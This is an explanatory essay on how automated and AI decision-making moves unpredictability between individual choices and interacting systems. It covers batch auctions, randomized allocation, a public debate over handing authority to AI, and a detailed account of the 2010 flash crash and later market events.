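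The danger is that trading programs can switch from buying to selling. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) suggests that financial institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other one. On an ordinary day, a program may buy shares that have fallen, but in a crisis it sells, and whoever sells first gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved quickly and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

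Danielsson expects AI to make this worse in two ways. Institutions that use the same few models are more likely to start selling at the same time. And because central banks respond at human speed, programs that predict help will come too late are more likely to sell immediately. The slides give no measurements for either prediction, and both depend on AI controlling enough money to move prices and on too few buyers taking the other side. AI would also have to do worse than what came before it, which already had a poor record. Danielsson mentions August 2007, when funds with the same strategies sold together.

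In *The Black Swan of Cairo* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2011), Nassim Taleb, a former trader, and Mark Blyth, a political economist, argued more broadly that when governments suppress a system's ordinary ups and downs, it becomes fragile while appearing safe. Their examples included Egypt before its 2011 revolution and the economy before the 2008 crisis. A common illustration is a forest where rangers put out every small fire, so dead wood builds up until a fire starts that they can't control.

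This only works if something builds up during the calm. It can be debt in markets, where investors borrow more when prices seem steady, or bad habits in organisations. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how people come to accept a practice that breaks safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. But a driverless car that avoids a crash doesn't make a later one more likely by doing so, so steadier decisions aren't a warning sign in themselves.

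### When predictions replace rules

Better decisions in one department can also make the next department's work harder. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) contrast rules, which require the same action every time, with decisions that depend on a prediction. Following a rule means ignoring useful information, but it lets others know what to expect.

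If a shop's customers want either 80 or 120 loaves a day, equally often, and the shop always orders 100, it throws away 20 loaves half the time and runs 20 short the other half. An AI system that predicts demand perfectly would let the shop order 80 or 120 and avoid both problems. But the bakery, which used to supply 100 loaves every day, would then have to cope with orders that vary by 20 in either direction. Demand was already unpredictable, but the fixed order had protected the bakery from it at the shop's expense.

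How much this matters to the bakery depends on its other customers. If it supplies 100 such shops and their sales vary independently, the standard deviation of the total order is 200 loaves, or 2% of the average. If the orders rise and fall together, it is 2,000 loaves, or 20%. The shops could remove most of the problem by sending the bakery their forecasts a day early.

Agrawal and colleagues treat the difficulty of coordination mainly as an obstacle to AI adoption, and they expect the benefits of AI to grow as it becomes cheaper for organisations to change their processes. Their argument supports a lasting shift of unpredictability only where partners can neither see the predictions nor adapt to them.

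### An exact conservation law, and its limits

These arguments show how unpredictability can move, but none shows that the total stays the same. In 1945, the American engineer Hendrik Bode published an exact result of that kind in control engineering. It applies to feedback systems such as a car's cruise control, which measures the speed and adjusts the engine to counter hills and wind.

Let S(ω) be the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its effect without feedback. When the size of S is below 1, feedback reduces the disturbance, and when it is above 1, feedback makes it worse. Under certain conditions:

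∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two have to balance. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies from 0 to 1. Since ln(0.1) is −2.3, the logarithms at other frequencies must add up to +2.3. If the controller spreads this evenly over frequencies from 1 to 10, disturbances there become 29% larger. If it can only use frequencies from 1 to 2, they become ten times larger.

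The system must be linear, so that a disturbance twice as large has twice the effect, and its behaviour must not change over time. It must be stable both with and without feedback. At high frequencies, the combined response of the controller and the process it controls must fall at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency. If the process is unstable without feedback, like a broomstick balanced on a hand, the integral is positive and the trade is worse. If the response falls more slowly, the integral can be negative, and feedback can reduce disturbances at every frequency.

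Bode's integral is only an analogy for institutions, because banks and markets change their rules and react differently to large losses than to small ones. The integral also compares slow disturbances with fast ones, not common errors with rare disasters, so it can't show that reducing everyday mistakes makes a catastrophe more likely.

The total variance can fall even where Bode's law holds exactly. Suppose the disturbances have a variance of 10 at frequencies from 0 to 1 and a variance of 1, spread evenly, from 1 to 10. Variance changes with the square of S, so the controller that spreads its losses over the wider range cuts the low-frequency variance from 10 to 0.1 and raises the high-frequency variance from 1 to about 1.67. The total falls from 11 to about 1.77. If the two starting variances were swapped, the same controller would raise the total from 11 to about 16.7.

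So unpredictability removed from individual decisions does not necessarily return in the interactions between machines. Anyone who claims that it has needs to show it case by case.

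## Whether unpredictability should stay with people or be contained among machines

Because the amount of unpredictability isn't fixed, designers have some choice over how much there is and where it occurs. They could leave the most important decisions to people. They could let machines decide, but limit how quickly one machine's actions affect another. Or they could make machine decisions partly random, so that the machines don't all fail on the same cases.

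### Keeping people in charge

Because people judge similar cases differently, others are less likely to repeat one person's mistake. People also act slowly, which gives others time to react. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), on a speech by the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden, contrasts human herds, in which people hesitate and panic at different speeds, with AI agents that could all sell at once. Someone who loses under a human decision can often ask another person to review it.

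In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view often begin by arguing that once statistics show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, they say, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even unethical.

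Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

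The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February, he had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Mills also quotes him saying that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

The argument from driverless cars is about average harm, and it mostly leaves out failures that happen together and whether anyone can overturn a decision. Amodei's distinction addresses the worry about legitimacy one task at a time, but many sensible handovers could still add up to a system that nobody governs. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance or politics, without any machine having formally taken power.

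People may also be unable to keep up. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic". She was referring to agents that trade in markets or do people's shopping, such as refilling the fridge on request. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that its existing rules could handle AI. If checking an action takes 30 seconds, a system that takes 1,000 actions a minute needs 500 people checking at once. Most of them would approve nearly everything, and Bainbridge's work on industrial plants suggests that they would soon stop paying attention.

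Defenders of human control can reply that people need to decide only the important cases. This works for a criminal trial, where everyone can see that the decision is important, but less well when the damage comes from many small decisions. One mistaken $30 refund hardly matters, but 600 of them in a day might, and a rule that sends only large refunds to a person wouldn't catch them.

### Loosening the links between machines

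If machines make the small decisions, designers can still limit how fast and how far each machine's actions affect the others. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) makes a detailed proposal of this kind for stock exchanges. It argues that the usual design of exchanges creates a wasteful race for speed.

On most exchanges, firms post offers to buy or sell, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish and colleagues studied two products that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute, but in 2011 the correlation between their price changes over a thousandth of a second was only 0.008. So when the Chicago price jumps, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the fastest firm can buy at the old price.

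Budish and colleagues estimated that this one pair of products gave fast traders opportunities worth about $75 million a year. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a new cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Suppose a dealer is offering 100 shares at $100 each when news makes them worth $101. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while other firms try to accept it. If nine other firms are as fast as the dealer, one of them will get there first nine times in ten, and the dealer will lose $100 each time one does. Dealers recover these losses by giving ordinary investors worse prices.

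Budish and colleagues would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which work like this:

1. For a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, traders submit, change or withdraw orders without seeing one another's.
2. At the end of the interval, the exchange adds up how many shares traders want to buy and sell at each price.
3. The exchange finds the price at which the two amounts match, and everyone who trades does so at that price.
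4. Unfilled orders carry over to the next auction.

The dealer now has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. Even if the dealer is too slow, two firms that have seen the news will each bid up to $101 for the 100 shares. Together they want 200 shares at any lower price, which pushes the auction price to $101, and the dealer loses nothing. A firm that is one millisecond faster than its rivals benefits only when news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, which happens 1% of the time.

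Trading programs can still disagree about prices under this design, but a chain of ten reactions, each to the price the last one produced, takes about a second instead of a few milliseconds. Budish and colleagues also expect firms to write more reliable code, because skipping checks to save time would no longer give a firm an advantage. And an investigator wouldn't have to work out the order in which messages arrived within each batch.

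Batching slows a dangerous feedback loop without weakening it. If each 1% fall in price triggers sales that cause another 1% fall, ten auctions a second could take the price down by about 10% in one second, too fast for anyone to step in. Giving people time to intervene would require minutes between auctions, which would be costly for investors who need to trade quickly. So the proposal is a good remedy for the speed race, but its benefits for stability are smaller and so far mostly predicted rather than observed.

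Exchanges may also resist it. In a talk published by the venture capital firm a16z crypto, Budish discussed how exchanges make money from data and speed, not from trading fees, and how this affects their incentives to change.

Simpler measures can also loosen links. A shopping agent could wait a day before making any payment it can't reverse, which would give its owner time to cancel. The owner could also limit its spending. If 10,000 agents each have a daily limit of $200, they can't waste more than $2 million in a day, no matter how correlated their errors are. But limits also block spending that would help. A trading program that has reached its limit can't buy when prices fall, even if its purchases might have steadied the market.

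### Adding chance on purpose

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman want algorithmic decisions to be less uniform, though they don't object to arbitrary decisions as such. In their view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces may be foolish, but she doesn't wrong the people she turns away, because she has no duty to them to pursue her own interests well. They think she would wrong applicants if she discriminated by race or broke a promise about how she would choose.

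Applicants rejected by one employer can try others. But if many employers use the same algorithm, the people it wrongly rejects may be unable to find work in a whole industry. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide.

Employers can't simply correct the mistakes, because they don't know which applicants the algorithm misjudged. But several models are often about equally accurate while making mistakes about different people. One might accept Alice and reject Juan, and another might do the opposite. If five employers each toss a coin to choose between these two models, Juan has only a 1 in 32 chance of being rejected by all five. Each employer has to toss its own coin, because if a vendor tossed one for all of them, Juan would have a 1 in 2 chance of being rejected everywhere.

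Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, add an argument from fairness, which they take from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving it to either of them outright ignores the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome thinks both should still have a chance if one claim becomes slightly stronger, so he proposes a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

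A lottery looks right for patients with survival chances of 51% and 49%, but much less so for chances of 99% and 1%. Jain and colleagues, adapting an objection by the philosopher Brad Hooker, accept that it would be very unfair if the patient with the 1% chance won. They therefore suggest a partial lottery. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, the 125 strongest would get places automatically, and the next 250 would enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 125 places.

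In one simulation, a lottery like this reduced the expected benefit from the places by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them also fell by more than 20%. The simulated decision-makers ranked people almost identically, so the gain would probably be smaller among employers who already disagree.

Jain and colleagues also tested lotteries on Swiss records of unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. About 44% of the people in the data stayed unemployed that long. Among the quarter whom the models ranked highest, the figure was only about 63%, so the rankings were far from certain. The researchers then trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got help, and people whom only some versions ranked there entered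 a lottery, with odds that depended on how many versions did so. For one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, and accuracy fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

They consider human inconsistency a poor substitute. Judges who disagree with one another don't give people chances in proportion to their claims, and because of prejudice, the same groups can still receive most of the bad outcomes.

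Still, a lottery can seem arbitrary to the person who loses. An applicant whom a lender rejects may feel she deserves a reason, even a selfish one. Creel and Hellman reply that the lender can have a good reason for using a lottery, and that if chance only selects the model, the model still evaluates her application. That answer may not satisfy her if she learns another model would have accepted her.

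The objection is stronger when there is nothing scarce to allocate. Jain and colleagues oppose randomising verdicts in criminal trials because a court has to judge each defendant on her own case, not in comparison with others.

### A thousand refunds a day

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 refund requests a day, of which 600 are valid. It uses one model, which normally gets 3% of the requests wrong. One day in 200, a faulty update makes the model refuse every request, including the 600 valid ones. These numbers and the ones below are made up so that the designs can be compared.

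Suppose the firm uses clerks instead. They normally get 8% wrong, but one day in 200, many of them misread a new policy and the error rate rises to 20%.

The firm could loosen the links by keeping the model but having it decide requests in ten batches of 100. Staff would check ten random decisions from each batch before the next one starts, and return to the previous version of the model if three or more were wrong. They would catch the faulty update in the first batch about 99% of the time. By then, 60 customers would have received a wrong answer, and the older version would get about 27 of the remaining 900 requests wrong. The checks would also produce about ten false alarms a year.

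The firm could add chance by using five models and picking one at random for each request. Suppose each is as accurate as the original and has its own faulty updates. On a day when one is faulty, it handles about 200 requests and gets 120 wrong, while the other four get 24 wrong in total.

An appeal is useful only if the second decision-maker doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. If both have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance of a repeat is p + ρ(1−p). The table uses a correlation of 0.1 for two clerks and 0.5 for two models.

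| Design | Average errors a day | Errors on a bad day | How often | Mistakes repeated on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 33 | 600 | 1 day in 200 | All |
| Clerks | 81 | 200 | 1 day in 200 | 17% |
| One model, in batches | 30 | 87 | 1 day in 200 | All, unless staff have replaced a faulty version |
| Five models, chosen at random | 33 | 144 | 1 day in 40 | About half |

On these numbers, the batched model does about as badly on a bad day as the clerks do on an ordinary one. Its weakness is appeals, but the firm could send those to clerks, who would decide far fewer cases than if they handled every request. This wouldn't correct every error, because some customers don't appeal, and those who receive refunds they didn't deserve have no reason to.

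The checks would also miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose an update makes the model refuse every customer with an accented letter in their name, and ten of them make valid requests each day. A batch would contain about one such request, so staff would almost never find three errors in a sample of ten. The model could keep refusing the same customers for months.

Using five models makes bad days less severe but five times as frequent. If the models share a data feed, one fault in it could still make them all fail together. Refunds aren't scarce, so Jain and colleagues' argument for lotteries doesn't apply. If a customer returns a broken kettle, the firm owes her the money whatever it owes anyone else. For refunds, it makes more sense to choose at random which decisions staff check.

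### Making failures less damaging

Some failures will get through any of these designs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society should put much more effort into resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Because they expect powerful models to remain widely available, they don't think making the models safe is enough. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the technology can do. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, such as those who resist driverless cars.

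Resilience also makes correlated errors less dangerous. If the bank in the loan example could survive a hundred bad loans at once, it could simply choose the model with the best average performance.

Breeden asks whether banks need systems for taking over each other's basic services during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. She also raises the possibility of requiring important firms to keep completely separate backup systems. These cost money every day and seem unnecessary until something fails, so firms have a reason to put them off. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are already adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

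Organisations also need people who can still do the work. The refund firm could have clerks decide 50 requests a day from start to finish. At the error rates above, this would lead to two or three extra mistakes a day, but the firm would have someone with recent practice when the model failed.

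## What flash crashes show

Traders and exchanges automated their decisions earlier than most industries did, so financial markets offer real evidence on questions that the refund example illustrated with made-up numbers. Everyday trading became cheaper with automation, and fast trading programs often seem to steady prices. But automated markets also have flash crashes, which are very fast, deep price falls that largely reverse within minutes or hours.

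The best-documented flash crash happened in the United States on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main share indexes fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, point out that someone who saw only the day's opening and closing prices would not have known it had happened. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 1,010 points for the day, or about 9%, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange where the plunge began. Accounts of the crash often mistakenly say that the Dow lost 1,000 points in those few minutes alone.

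The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. They released their main findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The plunge started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against losses, because the sale makes money if the index falls.

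At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Investors were already nervous about bad news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. The company used a program that split the order into small pieces. According to the joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the program was set to target 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

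Linking sales to volume normally keeps a seller from swamping a quiet market, but high volume doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The selling program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

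This loop probably couldn't have sustained itself. If each contract the program sold then changed hands three more times, it would add four contracts to the volume, and the program would sell another 0.36 of a contract in response. To sustain the loop, each contract sold would have to lead to about eleven contracts of trading. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At 9% of volume, that implies total trading of about 390,000 contracts, and other people's panic must have produced much of it.

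By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. A CME Group letter published by the SEC describes the last half-second. Traders sold 1,100 contracts, and the price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%. Almost half of that drop took five thousandths of a second, as the falling price triggered stop orders for about 400 contracts. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. For a fraction of a millisecond, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was 26 times its usual size.

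The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and trading resumed with an auction, so the pause worked much like one long round of the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues propose. The price steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

The pause covered only the futures, and the worst prices for individual shares came afterwards. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. One trade in Apple went through at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices, and exchanges later cancelled many of them. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

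CME Group (2010) replied to the joint report that its markets had "functioned properly" all day and its automatic controls had operated as designed. It also said the 75,000-contract order was genuine hedging and made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. The 1.3% figure is correct, but during the crash the seller was targeting 9% of trading volume.

### Three papers and three explanations

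Researchers have unusually good data on the crash but still disagree about what caused it. At least three papers have the main title *The Flash Crash*, and each emphasises a different mechanism.

Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade over four days, including the buyer, the seller, the price and which side started the trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading on the three days before the crash and classified sixteen as high-frequency traders. Together, these sixteen accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the mutual fund company's order. In the minutes before the plunge, long-term sellers were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted.

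Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the fast traders had changed their behaviour during the crash, by comparing their holdings with the price second by second. Both on ordinary days and during the crash, the fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, over periods of a few seconds. The relationship between holdings and price did change for slower market makers, firms that make money by offering to buy and sell throughout the day.

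The fast traders also kept trading during the crash. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that fast traders made the crash worse without triggering it, and the later result is compatible with that. Just before the pause, fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further. A program that sells when the price falls slightly may do little harm on a day with plenty of buyers, but it adds to the fall when there are hardly any. A regulator checking each of the sixteen accounts for unusual behaviour might have found nothing wrong.

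The second paper, *The Flash Crash* (Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, 2019), examines the link between the E-mini in Chicago and SPY, a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When E-minis become cheap compared with SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis in Chicago and sell SPY in New York. This gives someone selling in Chicago indirect access to buyers in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this link broke down just before the crash, and the seller had to rely on the few buyers left in Chicago.

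At the worst moment, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close in milliseconds. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that trading at these prices cost the mutual fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of its order. A separate analysis of exchange-traded funds, summarised by the CFA Institute, also found that the division of trading among many venues helped explain the extreme prices.

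Arbitrageurs may have stopped trading, despite the easy profit, because prices were already moving too fast to trust. In that case, the breakdown would be an early symptom of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood.

Delays in the public price feed might explain the arbitrageurs' caution. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades began reaching the feed later and later at about the same time as the crash started. A program that relied on the feed would have seen New York prices that were out of date and probably too high, so its owner would have had good reason to withdraw. When the delay reached 90 seconds, reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the market started to recover almost immediately.

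The exchange's pause happened at nearly the same moment, so either the label or the pause could explain the recovery. The pause might also have given the feed time to catch up, or the feed's delay might have been only a side effect of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their findings about the feed "preliminary and tenuous".

They also compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Investors were just as worried that afternoon and the price followed a similar path, but without the sudden plunge. Worried investors and many fast trading programs therefore aren't enough to cause a flash crash.

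All three papers are limited by the difficulty of re-running a decision in a market. Aldrich and colleagues point out that outsiders don't have the trading programs' specifications, can't replay what the human traders would have done, and have to separate several possible causes that occurred together. The records show who sold what to whom, but not what would have happened if the mutual fund company had set a minimum price. Full inspectability requires answering that kind of question.

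### The trader who logged off

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader from west London. Fortune (2015) reported that this was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash.

According to the complaint described in CFTC (2015), Sarao had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large orders to sell E-minis. The software kept moving the orders so that they stayed at least three or four price levels away from the best offer. Other traders could see them and might conclude that many people wanted to sell, but the orders were unlikely to be filled, and the software eventually cancelled nearly all of them. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing. The CFTC alleged that Sarao had run the software for more than two hours before the plunge,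 with close to $200 million of orders putting downward pressure on the price.

The trading record that Kirilenko and colleagues used covers every trade but leaves out orders that never led to one, so Sarao's fake orders would not appear in it. To find them, an investigator has to follow how the order book, the list of all offers to buy and sell, changes from moment to moment.

Aldrich and colleagues did have millisecond-level E-mini order data for the ten best price levels on each side. They confirmed that sell orders had piled up well away from the market price in the hour before the crash, as Sarao's method would produce. But across several days of data, they found that such pile-ups had almost no power to predict the next price movement. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, though they couldn't entirely exclude it because some firms might have been using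 programs to detect exactly that pattern.

The timing also counts against the simplest version of the charge. Slashdot's *Whatever Happened to the 'Flash Crash' Trader?* quotes the writer Liam Vaughan, at second hand, as saying that Sarao logged off at 7:40 p.m. London time, a minute before prices plunged. If that's right, he can't have been pushing prices down during the worst minutes, though he may have helped make the market fragile beforehand.

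Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a proposed settlement of the civil case, he admitted the CFTC's allegations, including that he had manipulated the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, one of them 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016). In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). He had helped the government find other cheats, and prosecutors had asked the judge not to send him back to prison.

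Sarao's plea is good evidence of what he did, but not of what his orders caused, because he could know no better than the researchers how thousands of other accounts had responded to them. It would hardly be reassuring if he did cause the crash, since that would mean one man with modified retail software could set off a market-wide plunge.

### Human triggers and machine amplification

A flash crash can start with a human decision but grow large because of automated trading. In 2010, people chose to sell $4.1 billion of futures in a volatile market and set a program to sell without regard to price. Other firms' programs then turned the large sale into a plunge. Two later events show how much the roles of people and programs can vary.

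On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares on several European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index fell by about 8% at its lowest point, then recovered most of the loss. It was a public holiday in Britain, so fewer people than usual were trading.

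The trader's order clearly triggered the fall. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, found that the trader had been able to override a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. The bank also had no control that would have rejected the whole order. It is much less clear how far machines amplified the fall, because the regulator's case was about the bank's controls and didn't separate the effect of Citigroup's own sales from that of other firms' programs.

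Nobody could find what triggered the swing in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014. Shortly after 9:30 a.m. in New York, prices shot up and came back down within about 12 minutes. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but they didn't explain the sudden movement. Five American agencies studied the trading data and published a joint report that did not identify a single cause. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017) notes that the report does discuss a reduction in traders' offers to buy and sell.

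One way to measure amplification is to estimate how far a sale of a given size should push the price, then compare that with the actual change. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, did this for five crashes. In the two flash crashes among them, prices temporarily fell further than predicted, which suggests that selling very quickly makes the temporary fall larger. In the crash of 1929, prices fell less than predicted. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest this was because people sold more slowly and markets were less connected.

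This supports the argument for loosening the links between trading systems. It doesn't show that programs are inherently worse than people, because the result is about how fast someone sells, and an owner can tell a program to sell slowly. The mutual fund company could have spread its order over a day.

### What fast traders do when prices jump

Crashes are rare, so a fair judgement of automated trading must also count its benefits on ordinary days. Sokolov cites several studies which found that as fast trading grew, trading costs fell and prices reflected news more accurately. One such cost, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, is usually $12.50 for the E-mini, or about 0.025% of a contract worth more than $50,000. According to CME Group's letter, the gap stayed that small for most of the hour around the crash.

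The savings may come mostly from automation in general rather than from the race to be fastest. Sokolov and Andriy Shkilko studied the microwave towers that carry prices between Chicago and New York. Heavy rain or snow disrupts the signal, so the firms that use it temporarily lose their advantage. When this happened, trading became cheaper for everyone else and prices became less volatile. The same thing happened when a provider of the technology changed its business model and speed differences between traders shrank. These results support Budish and colleagues' view that the speed race itself costs other investors money.

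*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) also gives direct evidence of how high-frequency traders behave in a crisis. It uses Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that identify the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. The study divides trading in the 40 largest stocks into 45.2 million ten-second intervals and picks out the most extreme 0.1%, or 45,200 intervals. In these, the price moved by an average of 0.48%, more than 17 times the usual amount.

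On average, fast traders traded a net 243 shares against the price movement, buying when others were driving the price down and selling when others were driving it up. They traded even more against the largest movements, a net 546 shares. But they behaved very differently when more than one stock made an extreme move in the same ten seconds. The table gives the figures from the version of the study in Sokolov's thesis.

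| | One stock moves | Several stocks move together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extreme moves | 43% | 57% |
| Average price change | 0.49% | 0.47% |
| Fast traders' net trading per stock | 1,296 shares against the move | 549 shares with the move |

The average of 243 shares combines strong support in one situation with mild pressure in the other. A regulator who looked only at the average would conclude that fast traders reliably steady prices during extreme moves, but in more than half of those moves they don't.

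Brogaard and colleagues think the reason is ordinary caution. A firm that buys one falling stock from sellers risks little, but a firm that buys ten can lose on all of them at once. They estimated that if prices moved badly against the fast traders over the next ten seconds, the group stood to lose $936 when one stock was making an extreme move and over $5,000 when more than ten were. Each firm has good reason to cut back as its risk grows, but the firms tend to reach that point at the same time, a correlation that hardly shows on a normal day.

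The study still gives little evidence that fast traders cause these events. When they traded more heavily in the direction of a price change, an extreme move in the next ten seconds was, if anything, slightly less likely. Fast traders usually trade in the direction of price changes, but after adjusting for the size of the movement, they did so less than usual, even when several stocks moved together.

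The data also have limits. They cover one exchange, which handled 30–40% of trading in the stocks, so the firms could have been doing the opposite elsewhere. Two-thirds of the extreme moves came from the three worst months of the 2008 financial crisis. The extreme moves averaged half a percent, far smaller than the 2010 crash.

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion with 74 large, medium and small Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010. They found that fast traders made extreme 1.5-second price movements significantly worse and that slower traders helped prices to recover. The choice of stocks may explain the difference. Brogaard and colleagues' main results cover only the largest companies, where there are usually plenty of other traders, and fast traders may do less to steady prices in small stocks. The length of the interval seems to matter less. Brogaard and colleagues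 got much the same results with one-second intervals as with ten-second ones, which suggests that fast traders don't simply push prices for a second or so and steady them afterwards.

### The missing record before automation

Even if everyone agreed about the 2010 flash crash, it wouldn't be clear that automation has made markets more fragile. To show that, we would need to compare how often markets crashed and recovered when people did the trading, but the detailed studies of fast trading all begin after programs had taken over much of the market.

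Markets had fallen violently before then. On 28 May 1962, the Dow fell 5.7%, and it regained most of the loss the next day. The ticker that reported prices ran more than an hour late, so investors were selling without knowing the current prices, a problem similar to the delayed feed in 2010. But the surviving records are much coarser than the account-by-account data that Kirilenko and colleagues had, so they can't show whether the traders who normally steadied prices withdrew, or how many shorter crashes went unnoticed.

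On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%. The crash is a poor example of a market without automation, because many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a formula for selling futures as prices fell. People still carried out most of the trades, but they followed similar rules, so they sold together.

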